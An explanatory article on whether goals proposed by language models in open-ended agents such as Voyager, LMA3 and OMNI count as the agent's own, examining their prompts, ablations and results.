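# Whether Goals Proposed by Language Models Belong to the Agent

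## Open-ended agents and three senses in which a goal can be an agent's own

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems work on tasks that people give them. An open-ended agent has no final task and keeps taking on new ones, usually inside a game or a simulated world. Since 2023, several research groups have used language models to choose those tasks. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text, mostly text that people wrote. When a model proposes a goal and an agent pursues it, the goal might be the agent's own or a human preference carried over from the training data.

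Minecraft is a video game in which players dig, gather materials and craft tools, with no fixed end goal. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays it with the help of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. In one example, the agent has a wooden pickaxe and three pieces of stone. GPT-4 receives a written description of the situation, responds that a better pickaxe would be more efficient, and proposes crafting one stone pickaxe. The rest of the system then writes and runs code to craft it. Nobody asked for a stone pickaxe, but anyone who has played Minecraft would recognise the suggestion, because most beginners make one next.

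### The parts of such an agent

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of mostly human text, and so picks up facts and patterns in what people say they enjoy, attempt and avoid. In post-training, the developer trains it further, for instance on examples of good answers, so that it follows instructions and behaves consistently. In the pickaxe case, the knowledge that stone tools follow wooden ones presumably comes from pretraining, while the readiness to propose one tidy task when asked probably owes more to post-training.

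On its own, a language model only returns text in response to text. The scaffold is everything that turns it into an agent: the prompts, the memory files, the tools and the control loop that repeatedly calls the model. *Hands-on LLM-based Agents* (Hu, Ren et al., 2025), a tutorial for general readers, sorts the functions of the Minecraft system into planning, tool use, memory and reflection, where reflection means revising code after errors. GPT-4's parameters don't change during play. The scaffold stores the list of finished tasks and the working programs, and GPT-4 has access to them only when the scaffold puts them into a prompt. So the differences between runs of the agent lie mostly outside the language model, which matters for deciding whose goal the pickaxe is.

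"Open-ended" also has a stricter meaning. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) say that an observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time *t*, the process generates something new to that observer at some later time. The observer may be a person or an algorithm that measures novelty. An agent whose goals are to count to ever higher numbers is open-ended to an undemanding observer but not to a demanding one. Nobody could confirm that an agent meets this definition, because that would take forever. In practice, researchers use the term for agents that keep producing new goals for as long as anyone runs them.

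An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") sets and pursues its own goals. A system's goal generator is the part that outputs the next task to attempt. In the Minecraft agent, GPT-4 is the goal generator when it is prompted to propose a task.

### Why designers turned to language models

Autotelic agents are older than the current language models. Their designers borrowed the idea of intrinsic motivation from psychology, where it means doing something because it is enjoyable in itself, and tried to express it as a formula. One family of formulas rewards novelty, so the agent seeks situations or behaviours unlike those it has met before. But a learning agent optimises the formula as written, even if it doesn't capture what the designers intended. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out in *OMNI* that an agent can satisfy a novelty measure by producing many trivial solutions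 that differ on the surface.

Another approach uses learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, used it to choose tasks for an earlier Minecraft agent. In the version that Zhang and colleagues built on this work, the system tests the agent periodically and keeps a running average of its success on each task, *p*<sub>recent</sub>. It then smooths that average again to get a slower one, *p*<sub>gradual</sub>. After a reweighting that favours tasks with low success rates, learning progress is the absolute difference between the two:

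|*p*<sub>recent</sub> − *p*<sub>gradual</sub>|

A task on which the agent's success rate has recently risen from 10 to 30 per cent scores high. A task on which it has stayed at 0 or 95 per cent for a long time scores zero. Because the score uses the absolute difference, a task at which the agent is getting worse also scores high, so the agent goes back to practising skills it is forgetting.

This works well for finding tasks of the right difficulty, but it does not separate useful tasks from pointless ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations indefinitely. Each arrangement is learnable, so the agent can keep making progress and being rewarded with more silverware tasks. A large enough world contains countless tasks like this, and filtering for learnability does not remove any of them.

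Their remedy was to ask a language model which of the learnable tasks are interesting, and they call a model used this way a model of interestingness. They argue that language models have already absorbed human notions of what is interesting, because people constantly write about what excites or bores them. If a model can imitate people's ability to recognize what is interesting, designers don't have to define it.

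That argument is also the main reason to doubt that the resulting goals are the agent's own, because designers chose language models for the human taste they carry. Yet in the same abstract, Zhang and colleagues suggest that their method could be seen as "AI selecting its own next task to learn". Both descriptions can be true only if a goal can be an agent's own even when the agent learned its taste from people.

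### Location, origin and endorsement

The phrase "the agent's own goal" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about these systems comes from not distinguishing them.

In one sense, a goal is an agent's own if the goal generator is inside what counts as the agent. The technical literature mostly uses this sense. Sigaud and colleagues call an open-ended agent extrinsic if the goal generation process is external to it, as when an environment supplies a goal along with each observation and reward. They call it autotelic if the process is "fully internal to the agent". They also allow for teachable agents, whose internal goal generation other agents can influence through demonstrations, instructions or feedback. These definitions appear under the heading "The origin of goals", but they specify only where the generator is, not where the content of its goals came from.

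Applying the definition requires knowing what is part of the agent. Sigaud and colleagues formally define a goal-conditioned agent as a function that takes the history so far and the current goal, and returns a probability for each possible action. Because the goal is an input to this function, a goal generator that is internal to the agent must belong to some larger agent, and the formalism does not specify that agent's boundaries.

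Wang and colleagues split their program into components, including one that proposes tasks and another that writes the code to carry them out. If the code-writing component is the agent, the goal of making a stone pickaxe came from outside and the agent is extrinsic. If the agent is the whole program, including GPT-4, the goal came from inside and the agent looks autotelic. The system's builders have described it both ways. In the lecture *VOYAGER*, Xie (2023), one of the builders, first described supervised agents, which are given one task after another, and then asked, "Why not let the agent propose the task itself?" But the team's prompt instructs GPT-4 to "act as a mentor" to a player whose ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible.

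Once we specify what counts as the agent, we can usually tell from the program whether its goals are generated internally. But this shows little about whether the goals are the agent's own in any richer sense. A thermostat that picks its next target temperature with a built-in random number generator generates its goals internally, but few people would say it has goals of its own in that sense.

The origin of a goal is where its content comes from, which can be human even when the goal is located inside the agent. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) calls its agent autotelic because the agent generates its own goals and computes its own rewards, and describes the language model that generates the goals as a "(crude) model of human interests". So although the goals are located in the agent, their origin is, at least in large part,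 human.

The goal of crafting a stone pickaxe has several origins. GPT-4 could have learned the usual order of tools from the many wikis, forums and guides that players have written about Minecraft. The game's designers also reward the step with an advancement called "Getting an Upgrade", as a player who wanted the rule changed explains in *Getting An Upgrade Advancement Now Requires Copper Pickaxe*, a post on the game's feedback site. Wang and colleagues did not ask for a stone pickaxe specifically, but their prompt's criteria for the next task include that the player should "upgrade my equipment and tools using better materials". The character's situation mattered too, since it already had a wooden pickaxe and enough stone. For an empty inventory, the example answer in the prompt is to get a wood log.

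These contributions differ in how strongly they support calling the goal the agent's own. The wooden pickaxe in the inventory came from the agent's earlier activity, so the new goal does depend on its history. But the step to the next material follows a progression that players established long before.

A goal is an agent's own by endorsement if the agent evaluates it, could reject it, and holds to it on reflection. This is the most demanding of the three senses and perhaps the closest to what people mean when they say that a friend has made a goal her own. An employee who comes to believe in a project her manager gave her can make its goal her own, even though it started outside her and someone else devised it. Conversely, a craving that arises within a person is not his own in this sense if he would gladly be rid of it.

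GPT-4's line about efficiency gives a reason for the task, but it does not show endorsement, because Wang and colleagues' response format requires reasoning before any task. Giving up a task does not show much either. When the code fails four times in a row, a fixed rule makes the control loop request another task, whether or not anything in the system still favours the old one. Something in the agent may still endorse the pickaxe task, but the example includes no situation that could have revealed whether it does.

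So the pickaxe goal is internal if the agent is the whole program. It came mostly from humans, though the agent's own situation contributed, and whether the agent endorses it is unknown. The earlier Minecraft agent of Kanitscheider and colleagues instead chose its next task based on its own record of success and failure, which is about as personal a basis for choosing as a program can have. But researchers had curated the tasks it chose from, and no part of the method evaluated whether a task was worth doing.

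### What kind of evidence bears on each sense

An agent's code and prompts answer most questions about a goal's location, because they show which component outputs it. They also show part of the goal's origin, namely what the designers wrote into the prompt, but not what the model learned in training.

A better way to identify where a goal came from is to change one ingredient, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the goals change. A researcher could delete the criterion about upgrading and run the pickaxe case again, swap in a different language model, or rename every item in the game so that what players have written no longer applies directly. If the model still proposes the pickaxe after the deletion, that criterion was not its only source. Without a test of this kind, researchers cannot separate the sources from a single output.

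Comparing a model's goals with people's also gives limited evidence of where the goals came from. If a model and a group of human players choose similar goals, the model may have inherited the players' preferences. But stone pickaxes may simply be better than wooden ones, in which case any competent learner would come to prefer them, including one that had never read any text. A difference between the model's goals and people's doesn't prove independence either. The Minecraft agent sometimes proposed crafting a copper sword, which did not exist in the game at the time. No human player would have set that goal, and Wang and colleagues sensibly list it as a hallucination, a confident output with no basis in fact.

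Observation means leaving an agent without a task and recording what it does. It can show which goals turn up and whether the agent sticks with them, which is one part of endorsement, but it gives only weak evidence about the other parts. An agent that returns to the same project all day may be committed to it, or its memory file may keep putting the project back into its prompt. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to intervene again by editing the memory, offering a better alternative, or giving the agent a good reason to stop and seeing whether the reason makes a difference.

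Experiments cannot settle whether passing such tests is enough to make a goal an agent's own, or whether a goal's human origin counts against ownership. Those questions need philosophical argument. People get most of their goals from other people, and Colas and colleagues mention finishing college and learning the piano as examples. Anyone who argues that making a stone pickaxe is not an agent's own goal because the idea came from humans has to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to a person learning the piano.

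## How language models propose tasks: Voyager and LMA3

Wang and colleagues published the prompts for Voyager, their Minecraft agent, so a reader can compare the text GPT-4 received with the kind of task it returned and work out much of what the prompt writers and GPT-4 each contributed. Colas and colleagues also published the prompts for LMA3, an agent that learns to act in a simulated kitchen. In Voyager, the language model proposes a task and the agent then attempts it. In LMA3, the agent usually acts first, and a language model then describes what it did as a goal.

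### What goes into Voyager's prompt

The part of Voyager that proposes tasks, called the automatic curriculum, is a prompt to GPT-4. The prompt contains the designers' directives, a description of the agent's current state, lists of the tasks the agent has completed and failed, and some questions and answers about Minecraft.

Voyager's directives cast GPT-4 as a helpful assistant that tells "me" what to do next. They include the line "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible", along with the ambition to become the best Minecraft player in the world. "Me" is the game character, since no person is playing. A human wrote this goal, and GPT-4 proposes steps towards it. If the designers had written that the ultimate goal was to run a quiet farm, GPT-4 would presumably have suggested fences and wheat just as readily, but they did not test this.

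Eight criteria follow. Some concern form, such as the requirement that a task be a single phrase on a pattern like "Craft [quantity] [item]". Under another, the next task should be "novel and interesting". GPT-4 has some room to decide what counts as interesting, but not much, because the same criterion also lists rare resources, better materials and new discoveries.

The prohibitions shape the goals at least as much. GPT-4 must not suggest a shelter, even at night, because the player wants to explore and not stay in one place. It must also avoid all placing, building, planting and trading tasks, because Voyager cannot see the screen and so can't confirm, for example, that a hole has the right dimensions. Building is a large part of what people do in Minecraft, so someone who watched Voyager without reading the prompt might conclude that GPT-4 doesn't like building. The designers also revive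 the character with its inventory intact whenever it dies, which removes one of the ordinary reasons for wanting a shelter.

Voyager gives GPT-4 a description of the agent's state in stages, following what the designers call a warm-up schedule. The first prompts include only position, equipment, nearby blocks and a short list of core inventory items such as logs, planks and pickaxes. Nearby creatures are added after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven, the type of terrain after ten, and health, hunger and time of day after fifteen. Wang and colleagues wanted the agent to begin with basic skills and move on to more varied ones. So some of Voyager's sensible progress from simple to complex goals comes from the order in which the designers released information.

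The lists of completed and failed tasks are the most direct record of the agent's history. But the designers labeled the second list "Failed tasks that are too hard", and the program puts every failure under that label. A task that failed because GPT-4 wrote bad code, or because no sheep were nearby, appears in the next prompt as too hard.

Voyager uses GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, to ask five to ten questions that would help choose the next task and then answer them, with or without a page from a Minecraft wiki. The designers' example questions in the prompt include "What are the benefits of using a stone pickaxe over a wooden pickaxe?" and one about what a player could do after crafting a wooden pickaxe. The designers had therefore already mentioned the upgrade from wood to stone in this prompt, which is separate from the one with the criterion about better materials. Anyone who deleted that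 criterion to test where the pickaxe goal comes from would have to delete these examples too.

But the answers probably did not influence Voyager's first stone tools. GPT-4 receives them only after Voyager has completed fifteen tasks, and Voyager made its first stone tool after about 11 prompting iterations on average. An iteration is roughly one pass through the loop of writing and running code.

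A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program draws from those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, *T*, changes the draw by replacing each probability *p* with a value proportional to *p*<sup>1/*T*</sup>. At a temperature of 0.1, an option that was twice as likely as another becomes about a thousand times as likely. Wang and colleagues used 0.1 for the curriculum, "to encourage task diversity", and 0 for every other call. A temperature of 0.1 adds very little variety compared with 0, so a goal from Voyager is close to the most expected next task for a given prompt. Differences between runs must come mostly from differences in the worlds and in what has happened so far.

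### One task from prompt to skill library

In the stone pickaxe example, the control loop first fills in the prompt. Under the published schedule, the prompt would include the three pieces of cobblestone in the inventory only after seven completed tasks, because cobblestone, the material for stone tools, isn't on the short list of core items. GPT-4 then returns its reasoning and the task of crafting one stone pickaxe.

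Next, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to make one. The system uses the suggestion to search the skill library, which holds programs that worked before, and retrieves the five most relevant. A separate call to GPT-4 writes a new program, which can reuse the retrieved ones and functions that the designers supplied for basic actions such as mining a block or crafting an item. If something is missing when the program runs, those functions post a message, for example that the agent needs two more sticks. GPT-4 receives the message with any errors and revises the code.

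Another GPT-4 call then acts as a critic. Given the task and the agent's state, it judges whether the agent succeeded and gives advice if the attempt failed. This is simple when the task is to make a pickaxe, because the item is either in the inventory or not. Other tasks need more interpretation, and Wang and colleagues report that the critic sometimes did not recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider. GPT-4 therefore both proposes the goal and decides whether the agent has reached it, two roles that a person might otherwise fill.

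After a success, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program. The system stores the program in the library under that description, adds the task to the completed list, and prompts GPT-4 for another task. After four unsuccessful rounds, the system adds the task to the failed list instead, and GPT-4 may propose it again later.

The table divides the pickaxe goal by contributor. The last column is conjecture, since Wang and colleagues did not run these variations.

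| Contributor | What it supplied | What might happen if it were different |
|---|---|---|
| The designers | The aim of discovering many diverse things, the preference for better materials, the one-phrase format | With a farming aim, GPT-4 might propose a hoe or a fence |
| GPT-4's training | The knowledge that stone pickaxes exist, what they need and why they are better | A model that had never read about Minecraft would have to guess |
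| The game and this particular world | The recipe, and stone within reach | With no stone nearby, GPT-4 might propose exploring or hunting |
| The agent's history | A wooden pickaxe, three pieces of stone, the record of finished tasks | With an empty inventory, GPT-4 would probably propose collecting wood |

No contributor in this table has a fixed percentage share of the stone pickaxe goal, because the goal probably wouldn't exist if any one of the four were missing. The contributions also differ in kind. The designers supplied a standard for good tasks, GPT-4 supplied a candidate that met it, and the world and the agent's history determined which candidates made sense at that moment.

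GPT-4's own contribution is easiest to see in its mistakes. It proposed a copper sword and a copper chestplate, which did not exist in the game at the time and which the designers' prompts do not mention. GPT-4 most likely extended a pattern it had learned, in which each metal has its own weapons and armour. Minecraft's developers have since extended the pattern in a similar way, and the player who wrote *Getting An Upgrade Advancement Now Requires Copper Pickaxe* treats copper tools as an existing part of the game. So even a goal that no human player could have had at the time may follow ordinary human expectations about what such a game should contain.

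### What Voyager achieved

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times for 160 prompting iterations each. On average, it collected 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents they tested, and made its first wooden tool after 6 iterations and its first iron tool after 21. In one of the three runs it also made a diamond tool, after 102 iterations.

The best of the other agents was a version of AutoGPT, a popular program that splits a large goal into smaller ones. Wang and colleagues rebuilt it with GPT-4 as the planner and told it to explore the world and get as many items as possible. It needed 92 iterations on average to make a wooden tool. The human instruction was similar to Voyager's and the model was the same, so the large gap must come from the scaffold, which lacked Voyager's curriculum, critic and skill library. The library explains little of the early difference, since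 Voyager without it still made a wooden tool after 7 iterations.

The number of different items measures how well an agent follows the designers' instruction to discover diverse things, so it is also not a neutral measure of how well the agent chooses goals. An agent that spent its time perfecting one beautiful house would score badly.

The published item lists from the three runs give a rough picture of what stayed constant. They contain 63, 58 and 67 items, and 30 appear on all three. The shared items include a full suit of iron armour, a shield, an iron sword, and stone and iron pickaxes. Many of the other items depend on the landscape. The list from the run that crossed a desert and a bamboo jungle includes cactus, bamboo and scaffolding, and the list from the run through snowy country includes a snowball and spruce wood.

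This fits the low temperature, with the model, the prompt and the game's recipes producing a common core and the world adding local variation. But it doesn't show how much of the core comes from each source, since anyone who has iron and wants as many different items as possible will end up making iron boots. The lists also record what the agent obtained, not what GPT-4 proposed, and some items, such as dirt and gravel, were probably collected by accident.

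### The random and hand-made curricula

To find out how much GPT-4's proposals contribute, Wang and colleagues replaced them and left the rest of the system in place. In one version, the program picked each task at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained. The agent obtained 93 per cent fewer items than it did with GPT-4's proposals, which would leave about four. Wang and colleagues explain that some tasks are too hard when an agent attempts them out of order. For example, an agent that starts with nothing will fail if its first task is to obtain a diamond sword.

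The other replacement was a fixed list of ten tasks written by hand, which starts with mining three wood logs and ends with mining a diamond. It also did worse than GPT-4's curriculum, though Wang and colleagues don't say by how much in the text. They add that such a list takes expertise to write and ignores the agent's current situation. But the comparison favored GPT-4's curriculum, because the test counted how many different items the agent found, while the list was a route to a diamond. An agent that finished all ten tasks would have made or collected about a dozen kinds of item, plus whatever it picked up by chance.

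The random curriculum shows that the choice of the next task matters a great deal and that GPT-4 is good at making it. For comparison, removing the critic cut the number of items discovered by 73 per cent. The ablations don't show why GPT-4's proposals work. GPT-4 might have a sense of what is interesting, or it might simply know which items depend on which others.

A program that chose at random among items the agent doesn't yet have, but could make or collect with what it is carrying, could help to decide between these explanations. If it did nearly as well as GPT-4, the model's main contribution would be knowledge of Minecraft's recipes. The learning-progress method of Kanitscheider and colleagues would have been another useful comparison. If GPT-4 outperformed both, that would be better evidence that it contributes preferences as well as facts.

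Neither ablation helps determine whose goals these are. If a chess player improves by following a coach's suggestions and gets worse by following random ones, we learn that the coach knows chess, but not whether the plans belong to the player, the coach, or the people who wrote the books the coach read. To learn where the goals came from, Wang and colleagues would have had to vary the source of the proposals. They did switch from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to the June version and found roughly the same performance. But the two versions probably learned from much the same text, and similar item counts do not show that the proposals were similar.

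Wang and colleagues also let people take over from GPT-4 as the source of tasks, breaking large building projects into steps for Voyager to carry out. With this help, which included comments on how the structures looked, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game. In a separate test, they gave the system goals such as making a diamond pickaxe or a compass, and it succeeded in all three attempts at each. The code-writing part of Voyager works towards whatever text it receives as the current task, regardless of whether a person or GPT-4 wrote it.

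### LMA3 and goals that come after the deed

LMA3 stands for "language model augmented autotelic agent". It acts in CookingWorld, a text-based kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. The agent reads a description, picks a command such as opening the fridge or slicing an apple, and reads what happened. Each episode lasts 25 steps and starts with an identical kitchen. Colas and colleagues gave the agent no list of goals and no rewards.

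In the first episode the agent chooses commands at random. ChatGPT (a 2023 version of GPT-3.5) then receives the record of the episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each. Colas and colleagues call this part the relabeler. A separate call, the reward function, checks each description against the record. For every goal that passes, the agent stores the sequence of commands that achieved it and replaces that sequence if it later finds a shorter one.

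For the next 4,000 episodes, the agent picks goals at random from this collection. It replays the stored commands and fills the remaining steps with random ones, favouring commands it has rarely used. These extra actions lead to new situations, which the relabeler describes, adding more goals to the collection.

The goal generator starts work only after this. ChatGPT receives the record of the previous episode and up to 60 goals that the agent can already achieve. Its task is to combine two to four of them into "a new, interesting, or creative goal". For example, it proposed rearranging a yellow apple and a yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard by picking up and placing each one.

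The agent's own activity plays a larger part in forming goals in LMA3 than in Voyager. A simple goal enters the collection only after the agent has, according to ChatGPT, done what it describes. But ChatGPT still selects which events to describe, following a prompt for the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals" in the record.

LMA3's goals also included "waste food" and "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer". CookingWorld has a knife and a drawer, but it doesn't define tidiness or waste. Putting the knife away counts as tidying only to someone who has the human idea of a tidy kitchen. This is better evidence of human origin than the stone pickaxe, because Minecraft's recipes give any competent player a reason to want better tools, whereas nothing in CookingWorld gives the agent a reason to care where the knife is. The experiment can't show whether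 the words came from ChatGPT's pretraining or its post-training.

Colas and colleagues wouldn't regard this as a flaw. They argue that an agent learning alone can't be expected to arrive at goals that people care about. In their view, it must internalize human goals before it can build on them and contribute to a culture that people and machines share. Ideally it would learn from people directly, but current algorithms need far more interactions than a person could provide. So they use a language model instead, calling it an "imperfect model of human cultural transmission".

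How far LMA3 gets toward internalization depends on what "internalize" means. The agent acquires a dictionary that links descriptions to sequences of commands. The ability to judge what is interesting stays in ChatGPT, whose parameters don't change, and the agent can use it only by sending prompts. Without ChatGPT after training, the agent could still carry out the goals in its dictionary, but it couldn't describe a new one or judge whether it had reached it. A child who learns the piano from a teacher usually picks up some of the teacher's judgement along with the pieces, but LMA3's agent acquires only the equivalent of the pieces.

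### What changed LMA3's goals

Over 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions, although many overlap in meaning. To test whether it had also learned things that people would want done in a kitchen, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 goals by combining actions with objects, such as slicing the red apple or opening the dishwasher, and did not show them to the agent. After training, they searched its stored command sequences with a checker that recognises these goals perfectly. LMA3 could achieve 98 per cent of them, compared with 100 per cent for an agent trained directly on the list.

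That is a good result for an agent that started with no goals, but it isn't evidence of human taste, because a version without the goal generator and with simpler examples in the prompt also reached 98 per cent. The kitchen is small, so an agent that tries enough commands will eventually complete tasks like slicing the red apple.

The agent's goals depended partly on the examples in the relabeler's prompt. Colas and colleagues replaced the 11 example goals in the simpler prompt, such as roasting a white onion, with 11 more elaborate ones, which they call human advice. These included slicing and cooking an orange ingredient, and finding out whether a key holder has anything on it. With the same model and kitchen, the new examples produced a lasting increase in the diversity of the agent's goals, while adding the goal generator gave only a slight boost. The goals also became more complex, with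 more combinations of actions and slightly more use of general words such as "ingredient".

So a few lines of human text had more effect on the variety of goals than the component that invents them. Unlike the Voyager ablations, this comparison changes one human source and holds the rest fixed. The result also fits poorly with the claim that LMA3 "does not require any human or engineer input". The agent can run without the advice, but even the simpler examples are human text that shows ChatGPT what a goal looks like.

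The goal generator's proposals were conventional. Colas and colleagues report that its complex goals were all recipes of some kind, which differed in their ingredients or in qualities such as being vegetarian or colourful, although their own example of rearranging the cupboard seems to be an exception. They attribute the lack of variety to the kitchen environment, which offers little else to do. But the model may also associate kitchens strongly with cooking, and it isn't possible to tell from only one environment. The same kitchen did yield goals like packing potatoes and apples into the dishwasher, which probably began as random actions that the relabeler then described. If so, the agent's more unusual goals came more from its own random exploration than from ChatGPT's idea of creativity. That makes them in a way independent of human preferences, but acting at random is a poor reason to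 say that the goals belong to the agent.

Colas and colleagues compared the reward function's judgements with human judgements on 100 episodes. The function wrongly reported success about 9 per cent of the time and wrongly reported failure about as often. The agent's collection therefore includes some goals it never achieved. The agent cannot detect these errors because its only standard for success is ChatGPT's reading of the record.

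### Task proposal after 2023

Voyager and LMA3 ran on models from early 2023, so mistakes like the copper sword are a poor guide to what current models would propose. Researchers have kept the two systems' basic arrangement and developed it in several directions.

A language model can write goals in a form that a computer can check. In 2024, *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* described a system in which a language model writes each goal as code that computes the reward, guided by estimates of how difficult and how learnable the goal is. The agent then practises the goals on which it is making progress, so its own record again helps determine what it practises, as it did in methods that came before language models.

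Another is to use the proposed tasks as training data for the model itself. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, explore a set of tools and write its own tasks, for example in simulated customer service. Each task comes with code that checks the answer, one example solution and three examples of failure. The system discards the task unless the checking code accepts the solution and rejects the failures. The same model then attempts the remaining tasks and learns from its successes. Its average success rate on four existing sets of test tasks rose from 12.0 to 23.5 per cent.

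Here, unlike in Voyager and LMA3, pursuing the tasks changes the model's parameters, so some of its later behavior comes from tasks it proposed. However, the copy of the model that writes the tasks stays fixed, and success still means doing well on tests that other people designed.

Researchers have also begun to ask what agents do when no one asks them to propose a task. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) contrasts a 2025 agent whose prompt includes an explicit task-generation stage with Eko, an agent that is not told to propose tasks, create, experiment or play.

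## How language models judge what is interesting: OMNI and OMNI-EPIC

In the main version of OMNI, the language model only judges which tasks on an existing list are worth practising, whereas Voyager's GPT-4 makes up the next task itself. Zhang and colleagues begin with a long list of tasks that people wrote and a small neural network that can do almost none of them. This network, the learner, improves by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and a training algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. GPT-3, or GPT-4 in some experiments, serves as the model of interestingness. It never plays the game, and its parameters do not change.

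### From success rates to probabilities

OMNI starts from learning progress, the gap between a recent average of the learner's success on a task and a slower one. The method of Kanitscheider and colleagues had a weakness early in training. Its reweighting treats a high success rate as a sign that little remains to learn, but a learner that acts at random completes some easy tasks by luck. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how often random actions succeed at each task, *t*<sub>rdn</sub>, and rescale the learner's measured success rate, *t*<sub>eval</sub>:

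*t*<sub>norm</sub> = (*t*<sub>eval</sub> − *t*<sub>rdn</sub>) / (1 − *t*<sub>rdn</sub>)

If random actions complete a task 40 per cent of the time, a learner that also manages 40 per cent scores 0, and one that manages 70 per cent scores 0.5.

At each evaluation, the recent average moves a tenth of the way towards this rescaled rate, and the slower average moves a tenth of the way towards the recent one. The reweighting then stretches the differences between low rates. With the setting that Zhang and colleagues used, the function simplifies to:

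*f*(*p*) = 0.9*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1)

Suppose the slower average for a task is 10 per cent and the recent one is 30 per cent. The function turns these into 0.50 and 0.79, a gap of 0.29. For averages of 70 and 90 per cent, the gap is only 0.03. So the same 20-point gain counts about nine times as much on a task the learner has barely begun to learn.

Finally, the program standardises the scores across all tasks, passes them through an S-shaped function and scales them so that they sum to one. Each task's scaled score is its probability of being practised next.

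### The prompt and the factor of 0.001

GPT-3's judgements then change these probabilities. The prompt for one of the test games opens with "You are a player in a game" and sets the aim of learning as many different skills as possible. It lists tasks the player does well, then tasks for GPT-3 to label True for interesting or False for boring. Three worked examples come before these lists. In one, the player can already collect wood, and the sample answers label collecting two or three pieces of wood as boring, and making a stone sword or placing a furnace as interesting.

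The order in which the program asks GPT-3 about tasks depends on the learner's success rate at each one. The program places the task with the highest rate in the interesting set and asks GPT-3 which of the others are boring for a player who can do it. If that task is collecting wood, GPT-3 should label collecting two to ten pieces as boring. The program then takes the unlabeled task with the next-highest rate, perhaps placing a table, adds it to the interesting set, and asks again until every task has a label.

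So GPT-3 never has to pick out an interesting task. In practice, a task counts as interesting if GPT-3 has not rejected it as too similar to one the learner does better.

The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales. Suppose learning progress alone gives three tasks probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and GPT-3 labels the second one boring. The weights become 0.5, 0.0004 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum, 0.6004, gives probabilities of about 0.833, 0.0007 and 0.167. The learner now practises the second task about once in 1,500 times instead of two times in five. The first task is still five times as likely as the third, because GPT-3's labels can only lower a task's weight, and the ranking of the remaining tasks comes from the learner's own progress.

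### The Crafter and BabyAI tests

Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues removed the survival parts and kept 15 tasks they counted as interesting, such as collecting iron and making a wooden sword. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeat the interesting ones with a set quantity, such as collecting seven wood, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks, which they assumed the learner would always fail.

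BabyAI is a grid world in which the learner follows instructions such as going to a red ball and then opening a door. Its 1,364 tasks are sequences of up to five instructions. Zhang and colleagues ran each method ten times in each world, for 100 million time steps a run. They counted a task as learned once the learner succeeded at it at least 20 per cent of the time. The table gives medians across runs. The Crafter averages leave out the extremely hard tasks.

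| | All tasks equally likely | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: tasks learned, interesting or boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: average success, interesting and boring tasks | 3% | 42% | 56% |
| Crafter: average success, interesting tasks only | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI: tasks learned | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| BabyAI: average success, all tasks | 0.47% | 0.59% | 0.75% |

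OMNI's learner also did better on the boring Crafter tasks, although it rarely practised them. That makes sense, since a learner that is good at collecting one piece of wood already has most of the skill it needs to collect seven. In BabyAI, almost every task was too hard for every method, so OMNI's advantage there was statistically significant but came from a handful of easy tasks.

This is good evidence that the filter helps the learner. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 contributed human taste, because Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were interesting without surveying anyone. Their classification is debatable in places, since plenty of Minecraft players would find ten diamonds more exciting than a table. They also built an "oracle", a filter that used their own classification, and OMNI performed almost as well as the oracle in both worlds. GPT-3's labels therefore led to much the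 same training as the researchers' own would have. But the worked examples in the Crafter prompt had already shown GPT-3 that repeats of a mastered task are boring, which was the main thing it had to get right.

Another experiment suggests that the main Crafter test didn't require taste. Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a program that groups task descriptions by how similar their wording is and treats tasks in the same group as repeats. In shorter runs, it did about as well as GPT-3. It fell behind only when they added compound tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. A program that compares wording would class such a task as new, but GPT-3 could identify it as adding little for a learner that can already do both parts. The language model was therefore better at detecting redundant tasks. Human taste presumably includes this ability, along with much that Crafter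 cannot test.

### Predicting an interest and having one

Zhang and colleagues describe the model as suggesting "what humans would typically find interesting to learn next", but the word "human" does not appear in their prompts for Crafter or BabyAI. The Crafter prompt gives GPT-3 the role of a player who wants to learn, and the BabyAI prompt makes GPT-4 a mentor with the instruction "Predict which of these tasks are interesting". The human standard comes from the models' training text and from the researchers' own view of which answers were right.

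Predicting an interest is different from having one. A bookseller who dislikes romance novels can still learn which ones her regular customers will enjoy. If they hate a book she recommended, her prediction was wrong. Her own love of old railway timetables can't be wrong in this way, even if nobody shares it.

When the model and people disagree about what is interesting, Zhang and colleagues treat the disagreement as a fault in the model. They expect any model of interestingness to show flaws once a system optimises against it, and they propose to correct it with further human evaluation. This is a sensible way to correct a prediction, but it would be strange to correct somebody's interests this way.

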